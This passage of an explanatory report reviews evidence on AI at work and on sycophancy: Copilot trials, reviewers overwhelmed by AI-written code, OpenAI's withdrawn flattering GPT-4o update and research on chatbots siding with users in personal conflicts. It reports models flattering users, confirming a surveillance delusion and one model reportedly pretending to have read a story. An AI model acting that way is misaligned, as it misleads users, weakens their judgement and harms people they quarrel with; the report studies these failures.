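Staff seem to have been right about summaries, which Copilot users wrote better and in less than a third of the time. For data analysis in Excel, diarists reported a saving and were satisfied with at least 74 per cent of their uses of Copilot, but the people the department observed were slower and less accurate with it. Accuracy was also far lower with Copilot for slides, but there diarists were satisfied with only 54 per cent of their uses. This may be because a bad slide is easier to notice than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

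Eleven people are too few to support firm conclusions. Each task had three Copilot users and two or three colleagues without it, so one skilled analyst could have produced the Excel result. The Department for Business and Trade advises caution about these sessions, but it also concludes that they showed similar trends to the diaries and that bias therefore had little effect on the reported savings. Its own figures for slides and data analysis don't support that conclusion.

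The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. The evaluators had collected little data on productivity, so this does not show that it stayed the same. Some users spent the time they saved on training or a lunchtime walk. The walks benefited those users without adding to the department's output. One user with a hearing disability could relax a little in meetings because Copilot made it easy to recover anything they had missed. Measuring time saved would not have detected that benefit, which the evaluators learned of only by asking.

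The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and a comparison group of staff without Copilot for *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The comparison makes it easier to separate the tool's effect from differences between the two groups, although both surveys still rely on what staff say about themselves.

### From code written to software used

Even an accurate report of time saved would cover only one person's part of a job. Other people also have to work on software before it helps anyone, and three large studies from 2026 followed it into those later stages.

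*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a target for each engineer to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged with the help of AI. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which becomes part of the product when merged. By the tenth month, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

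Developers started using AI at different times, so He et al. could compare each developer's output before and after adoption, relative to colleagues in the same month. By this comparison, AI raised output by about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and the data do not show how much of it was due to AI. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. In code from before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant, which is consistent with the slowdown METR measured on mature projects.

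A public target can tempt people to meet the number without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues checked for this and found that the median change had instead grown from 35 lines to 61. But human oversight declined in code review, where a second person normally checks each change. As the load on each reviewer doubled, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not slower damage. The company's chosen measure, merged pull requests, reflected the gain in speed but not the decline in human review.

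Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180 per cent more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions that people can install).

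The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review, combine and launch what AI writes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions. As an illustration, give code C and human effort H equal weight and set both to 1 at the start. An elasticity of 0.25 then implies

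output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. A programmer who feels much faster may therefore be right about the coding but still overestimate how much sooner the software will be ready.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in data from 718 companies. After the companies adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the gains in coding did not fully carry over to the companies' software output.

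Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. New applications had become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they studied, which included Apple's and Google's app stores. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share attracted almost no users. The additional applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which.

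## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

A programmer who misjudges a coding assistant loses some time, but when a developer relies on users' judgement to train and choose its models, the users' mistakes affect everyone who uses the product. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, trained an update to GPT-4o partly on users' ratings and released it because the people who tried it had liked it. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days after the rollout began. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated people more than the facts warranted.

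The model was GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default since May 2024. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

### A reward signal made from thumbs ratings

In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, OpenAI combines several reward signals and decides how much each one counts. According to OpenAI, these signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

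OpenAI intended the April update to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI still says this signal is often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that an answer was good, since people also give one to answers that merely pleased them.

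Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither statement explains what that signal measured or how heavily it counted, but a made-up example shows how the problem could arise. Suppose that

total reward = (1 − w) × P + w × U

where P is the primary signal's score, U is the score for user approval, and w is the weight on approval. A candid answer gets 8 for P and 4 for U, and a flattering one gets 6 and 7. With w at 20 per cent, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.2. Now suppose two separate changes would each add 15 points to w. If OpenAI tests either change alone, the candid answer still wins, by 6.6 to 6.35. With both changes w is 50 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 6.5 to 6. OpenAI does test many adjustments independently before it combines them,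 so it could miss an effect of this kind until it examined the combined model.

OpenAI was already training on users' choices between answers when it added the thumbs signal. In the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) described how the company had come to rely on what its staff call user signals. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices they made. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions trained heavily in this way had hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. The approach also increased the number of daily users, which one of these people called a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that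 overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

### Four checks and a decision

OpenAI checked its models in four ways before release. The table follows OpenAI's account, except for the result of the safety evaluations, which comes from the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

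| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff who spent time talking with it | Some felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
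| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, choices between answers, and usage, among a small number of users | Users liked it |

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the checks that decided a launch measured it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

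According to the same investigation, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and tested the best few on users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people with over-the-top language. The team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

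In OpenAI's slightly different account, testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The difference matters because managers would have found a specific warning about flattery harder to overrule than a vague sense that something was wrong. Either way, OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' word alone. The company launched it "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

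OpenAI's choice to trust user data over a few employees' impressions was more defensible at the time than it looks now. A company that lets its staff veto whatever they dislike may end up imposing their taste on hundreds of millions of people. But the A/B test was not an independent check on this model, because it measured user approval, which training had already pushed the model to seek. A good result was likely whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering, so OpenAI could not tell from it which had happened.

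A/B tests can also favour flattery when user approval plays no part in training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay prompted by the episode, compares these tests to evolution. If a company releases only the updates that retain users, the behaviours that retain them will survive, including needless follow-up questions and a reluctance to admit ignorance. The essay describes this pressure as weak, because each test supplies only a single yes or no, and doubts that it had shaped models much by the time it was written. A reward signal is more powerful because it scores the model's answers throughout training.

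### Five days in April

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

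Users had complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit user whose much cruder idea ChatGPT had called genius and advised putting $30,000 into. OpenAI was more concerned that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

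Oddly, the public disliked a model that the test users had liked. OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which took too little account of how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment may be pleasant in one answer but grating by the tenth, when it is obvious that ChatGPT compliments every idea. People online could also compare their conversations and see that ChatGPT was praising everybody. The complaints may also have come from an unrepresentative minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's "most vocal users", and OpenAI's statements give no ratings from the full release, so the typical user may have liked the update as much as the testers did.

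The complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the worst version, but it went back to a milder one, a late-March release known internally as GG, because it did not want to lose that release's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Case reports can't show how many of these crises would have happened anyway, but they concern harms that people in crisis are unlikely to report with a thumbs-down.

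OpenAI's most important promise was to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to spot checks, improve its A/B tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

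In its first statement, OpenAI had instead proposed revising how it used feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This might detect flattery that people tire of, but it would not detect flattery they keep enjoying, because long-term satisfaction is still a measure of acceptance.

### GPT-5 and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. It had trained GPT-5 to be less agreeable. The Hungarian magazine PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that, by OpenAI's own measurements, sycophantic answers on targeted tests fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent with GPT-5. In early figures from real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones.

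Outside researchers found improvements too. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models and concluded that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that an MIT laboratory reported significant improvement in simulated crises, but that GPT-5 still did poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots.

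Many users were furious. They called the new model cold and organised under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. At first glance, users seem to have made the opposite error from April's by rejecting a system that served them better, and some of the evidence fits that reading. In an online question session, one user told Altman that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success", and mourned the model as a friend. People attached to a model that validates them may well feel a loss when a more honest one replaces it.

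The protesters also had other reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts by 381 X accounts between August 6 and 14. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. About 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, including one by someone who used it as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice.

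Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. An AI model sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of those with enough text to classify, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because a post could count towards two categories.

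| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Enthusiasts wrote these posts, so the shares apply to the campaign, not to ChatGPT's users in general. The categories also don't separate warmth from flattery. A person who praises GPT-4o's empathy may mean that it understood what they were asking, or that it always took their side.

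Complaints about competence are easier to interpret. One Reddit user quoted in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) had relied on GPT-4o to critique fiction because it caught symbolism and irony without prompting. The user said GPT-5 had made things up twice in one session and pretended to have read a story it clearly hadn't. An English-speaking user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. If these reports are accurate, both users got worse and less honest work from the new model, which is a reasonable ground for preferring the old one. The tests on which GPT-5 did better measured flattery and how the models handled crises, so they don't show whether it was worse at criticising fiction.

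Users also complained about OpenAI's conduct, and this complaint would have been fair even if GPT-5 had been better at everything. People had built habits and businesses around a product they paid for, and OpenAI took it away overnight. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7 against 14.9 per cent), but not significantly more likely to express grief. OpenAI (2026) later accepted part of this complaint, explaining that it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

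GPT-5 was therefore probably better aligned than GPT-4o for someone who was in a mental health crisis or needed a frank opinion, and possibly worse for a novelist. OpenAI could not have learned from the protests alone which users were in which group.

### User signals after the rollback

OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop user feedback from influencing later models too much. It kept using that feedback, and commercial pressure soon made it more important. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokeswoman defended the attention to return visits by saying that they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".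 Return visits are often a sign of usefulness, but users had also returned to HH.

In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In his memo, he made improving ChatGPT the priority and called for "better use of user signals". He gave a top ranking on LM Arena as an example of what he wanted. The Journal reports that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company carefully balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable.

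OpenAI has thus kept its users' reactions as a training signal and a business target, but has added more checks on how it uses them. It is hard to judge from outside how well those checks hold when they conflict with a growth target. The Journal reports that executives overruled employees who wanted to delay that December's release of GPT-5.2 to improve the model, but does not say whether sycophancy was among the employees' concerns. Some users have since complained that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, though TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reached a different conclusion after five informal tests.

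OpenAI says feedback from users who liked GPT-4o also led to improvements in personality and creative work in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds. After adding those options, it announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

That figure understates how many people wanted the model. Free users could not choose GPT-4o after August. Wu recounts that from September, OpenAI could also switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. This made GPT-4o less dependable for the people most attached to it. And 0.1 per cent of a service with more than 800 million weekly users could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure is relevant to a company deciding what to maintain, because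 it shows that only a small share of users would be affected, but it does not show whether GPT-5.2 served those people as well.

Some of them tried to build their own versions before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. The most recent snapshot still available dated from November 2024.

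## Flattering advice on personal conflicts

OpenAI's A/B tests of the April update measured whether users liked it, but not how its flattery affected their judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured both users' approval of flattery and its effect on their judgement in the same people. The study looked at advice about personal conflicts, where the chatbot gets only one side of the story, from someone who usually wants to be in the right.

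Most earlier research on sycophancy measured how often a model agreed with an explicit claim, such as "Nice is the capital of France." Cheng and colleagues studied social sycophancy, in which a model excessively affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. This can happen even when the model disagrees with the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them.

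### How often models sided with the user

The first study compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and versions of Claude and Gemini, with human judgements. For each model, the researchers calculated an action endorsement rate:

affirming answers ÷ (affirming answers + non-affirming answers)

Answers that took no explicit position did not count.

| Messages | Number | Models' average rate | Human rate |
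|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors readers had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% | 0%, by selection |
| Statements about potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% | Not given |

In the paper's headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, but that figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that models scored 38 to 55 points above the human rate on general advice, so the average model endorsed the user more than twice as often as people did.

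The 87 per cent covers only answers that took a clear side, which the typical model did for 885 of the 3,027 requests. In their preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also calculated explicit endorsements as a share of all answers. On that measure, nine of the eleven models still endorsed users more often than humans did, but two small models did so less often.

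The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and readers decide whether the writer was at fault. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the writer and called the intention to clean up "commendable". Gemini sided with the writer in 18 per cent of the Reddit cases and Qwen in 79 per cent.

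### What the advice did to people

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then tested the effects of such advice. The researchers registered their analyses in advance.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts, about conflicts such as household chores or a dispute with relatives. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the Reddit readers. They then wrote a message to the other person in the story and rated how right they had been, how willing they were to make amends, and what they thought of the adviser. The first experiment also varied the tone of the reply, and the second varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

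In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as leaving someone out of an event, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one condition and as the opposite in the other.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after flattering advice than after critical advice. People rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

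| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

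Compared with critical advice, flattering advice raised people's belief that they were in the right by 62, 43 and 25 per cent in the three experiments, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28, 21 and 10 per cent. In the first experiment, the average rating of that belief rose from about 3.3 to 5.3 on the seven-point scale, from probably wrong to probably right. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the experiment closest to ordinary use.

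The last row of the table shows behavioural intention, which acceptance models such as TAM are designed to predict. It was 13 per cent higher after flattering advice in both the first experiment and the live chat. A company would have picked the flattering chatbot whether it compared quality ratings, trust or intention to return. Because participants were assigned at random to the type of advice they received, the flattery caused both the higher acceptance and the greater reluctance to make amends.

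Some of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never uses the chatbot and so cannot rate it. In the live chats, fewer than 10 per cent of the flattering version's messages suggested considering that person's point of view, a much lower share than for the critical version. Participants apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of their messages to the other person after critical advice, but in only 50 per cent after flattering advice. The instructions had asked them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so these messages partly repeat the first rating in the table, but they also show what the other person would have read.

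### Why tone and labels did not help

The first two experiments tested whether flattery worked because the chatbot sounded like a friend or because people mistook it for one. A warm, informal tone didn't significantly change people's views of the conflict or their willingness to make amends compared with a neutral, machine-like one. When people were told that an AI had written the reply, they trusted the same text less, rated it lower and were less inclined to come back, but the flattery influenced their judgement about as much. Each experiment had roughly 800 people, so it could have missed a small difference.

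A likely reason is that neither change gave people the information they lacked. The flattering reply contained the same verdict and one-sided argument, whatever its tone or label. A reader who learns that an AI wrote the reply still doesn't know how the other person saw the quarrel, or that the model tends to side with whoever is asking.

Many people seem to have mistaken the chatbot's agreement for fairness. In the preprint, 7 per cent of participants' written comments on the flattering chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 per cent for the critical one, and the difference was not significant. In the second experiment, flattery had more effect on people who considered their adviser objective. Perceived objectivity may make flattery more persuasive, but people who already liked the verdict may also have been more willing to call the adviser objective. Cheng and colleagues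 suggest warning users about sycophancy itself. Such a warning would address this mistake more directly than a label saying that an AI wrote the text, but the experiments did not test it.

### How far the experiments support the conclusion

Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to find the user's behaviour unjustified rather than give balanced advice, so the results compare people whom a chatbot had defended with people whom it had blamed. Without a group that received no advice, the study cannot show how much of the gap came from flattery raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and add that people often read neutral replies as approval.

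In the live chat, there was also no independent judgment of who had been at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either side, so some of the people who felt justified afterward may have been. But because people were randomly assigned, the two groups had behaved equally well or badly on average. The advice changed people's opinions of their own conduct regardless of what they had done, and they can't rely on an adviser like that even when it happens to be right.

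The outcomes were also only stated intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. One of the three statements used to measure willingness to make amends was "I should apologize for what happened", which is easier to agree with than to act on. Stated intentions predicted software use only moderately well in Davis's early studies, so intentions to apologise or to return to the AI call for the same caution. The effect on what people do is probably smaller than the effect on what they say they should do. One session can't show whether people would tire of the flattery, as some users did with the GPT-4o update. It also can't test Cheng's worry, reported by Stanford (2026), that people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations.

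### Reddit readers as the standard

The claim that flattered people made worse judgments about the imagined conflicts depends on Reddit's verdicts being right. Reddit's users are not typical of people in general, and the researchers took the top comment's verdict as the consensus, so a post could count as a clear case even if many readers had disagreed. In the first study, Reddit had judged against the writer of every post, so a model could disagree with Reddit only by siding with the user. A model with different moral standards from Reddit's but no bias towards users would therefore have scored above zero.

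In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter published in *Science* in July, Meng (2026) agrees that the experiments show flattering advice changing people's intentions, but questions the comparison with humans. Meng objects that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent real social life, in which people flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). For example, a friend who hears about a quarrel is probably gentler than a stranger on Reddit.

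The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use AI in several roles. It defends using outsiders with no stake in the quarrel as the baseline, arguing that people often see AI as a neutral outsider, and says the result also held against the judgements of paid online workers. It says a comparison with friends could either widen or narrow the gap. If friends flattered as much as chatbots do, chatbots would look less unusual, but the chatbots' advice would be no better for someone who wanted an impartial opinion.

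Other researchers have tested for bias without deciding who was right, since a fair judgement of a conflict should not depend on who is asking. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) gave seven models the same accounts of conflicts, presented either as the user's own or as a third party's. When the account was the user's own, the models sometimes softened the criticism they gave in the third-party version, but more often left it out. Some replies avoided giving any judgement.

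*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) used 60 disputes. Every prompt included both parties' accounts, and only which party was the user and whose account came first changed. The paper also tested a remedy that let a model consult a copy of itself that did not know which side the user was on. The two models tested mostly deferred to the copy's verdict.

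### Newer models

All the models in the first study have successors. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four later models in April and May 2026. They took 1,000 conflicts from the same Reddit forum and presented each from both sides in separate conversations. The table shows the share of conflicts in which a model told both parties they were not at fault. The first column is for the consumer app or website, and the second is for the API, which developers and most researchers use.

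| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Some quarrels are nobody's fault, and the models had to choose between two verdicts, so it may be reasonable that they cleared both sides in a few of these cases. But that doesn't explain why the rates differ so much between models that judged the same conflicts, or between the app and the API for a single model. Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the consumer app, so an audit that uses only the API could understate how much flattery the public receives. Even these results date quickly, since OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data.

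The best recent figures on real conversations come from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic. It analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April in which people asked Claude what to do in their personal lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. A common pattern was for Claude to agree outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had heard only the user's account. The sycophancy rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9 per cent when they did not.

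These rates are lower than those in the *Science* paper partly because they cover every kind of user, not only people whom others had judged to be at fault. The classifier was also a Claude model, which may share some blind spots with the models it graded.

Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations that included this kind of pushback. On difficult test cases, Claude Opus 4.7 showed about half as much sycophancy in relationship advice as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because other things also changed. Cheng and colleagues warn that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The result is evidence against the strongest reading of that warning, since at least one company reduced the behaviour without being legally required to. But it doesn't show that companies will keep doing so if users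 leave for a more flattering competitor.

Anthropic doesn't know what users did after these conversations, or whom they would have asked instead. It cites a study in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that people are very likely to follow AI guidance even when the stakes are high.

### Support without flattery

Meng warns in the letter that reducing sycophancy could make AI seem less empathetic and less usable, and so reduce adoption. Some of this would hurt users, since someone who has just had a painful argument may need comfort before an assessment of their conduct. Counting affirming sentences won't distinguish appropriate empathy from harmful reinforcement because, as *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues, the same words can be either one, depending on the conversation.

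People also disagree about the milder cases. Klem and Peters used GPT-4o to judge whether replies had accepted the user's framing of a conflict when they should have challenged it, and had two people judge a sample of 100 replies. GPT-4o found this fault in 53 of them, one person in 31 and the other in 36. Their test of whether a model clears both parties avoids this problem because it only compares two verdicts and doesn't need a judge.

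A model that has learned not to flatter may blame people who did nothing wrong. For this reason, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method for reducing sycophancy, also reports how often its models are too critical. Excessive criticism annoys users, as needless refusals do, so their ratings are more likely to reveal it than to reveal flattery.

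## Thumbs-up ratings in Claude conversations that risk disempowering users

Cheng and colleagues chose which participants received flattering advice, so they could show what flattery causes but not how people rate it outside an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied records of ordinary people using Claude. It compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with signs in the same conversations that Claude might have led them into false beliefs or actions they regretted. Two of the paper's four authors listed Anthropic, which supplied the data, as their affiliation.

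### Situational disempowerment

By the paper's definition, three things make a person situationally disempowered, each of them a matter of degree:

1. they hold false beliefs about the world;
2. they make value judgements that are not authentically their own;
3. they act in ways that conflict with their values.

A conversation with an AI assistant is disempowering if it moves the user further in any of these directions. The word "situational" distinguishes this kind of disempowerment from having few options. A prisoner, for example, has little freedom but can still understand the situation and act on their own values within it.

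The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might describe the land accurately but pressure them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't really hold that view. Or they might know the facts and care about the forest, but lack time and ask the assistant to write their public comment, which then fails to express their position. The same errors could also work against the development.

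Some changes that people worry about don't count as disempowerment. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill but isn't disempowered. Deferring to somebody else counts only if it leads to one of the three outcomes. The definition covers much of what it means to serve a user's considered values, but leaves out harm to other people.

A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. Doctors have such potential too, because patients depend on them for treatment and for understanding their illness, but a good doctor doesn't misuse it. The paper calls disempowerment actualised when the conversation contains evidence that it happened, such as a user saying they regret sending a message Claude wrote.

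### How often Claude's conversations carried the risk

The main sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded these as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment potential. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

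| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions in different areas of life to Claude | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

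The severe forms are rare, but at this rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

Claude distorted reality more often by validating what users already suspected than by making things up, which it seldom did. For example, it answered "CONFIRMED" to someone who took technical glitches as proof of surveillance. It also made confident claims about what other people secretly felt. Users usually asked for these answers and rarely objected to them, which is why Anthropic thinks reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough.

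An AI model wrote these descriptions by summarising groups of similar conversations, so that no researcher had to read private chats. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool's summaries sometimes "assume the worst" and may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Sharma and colleagues reduced this problem by focusing on conversations the classifier had already rated moderate or severe. Their summaries are still better evidence of what can happen than of what a typical flagged conversation looks like.

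### How users rated these conversations

The researchers studied ratings in a different sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table compares the flagged conversations with that average.

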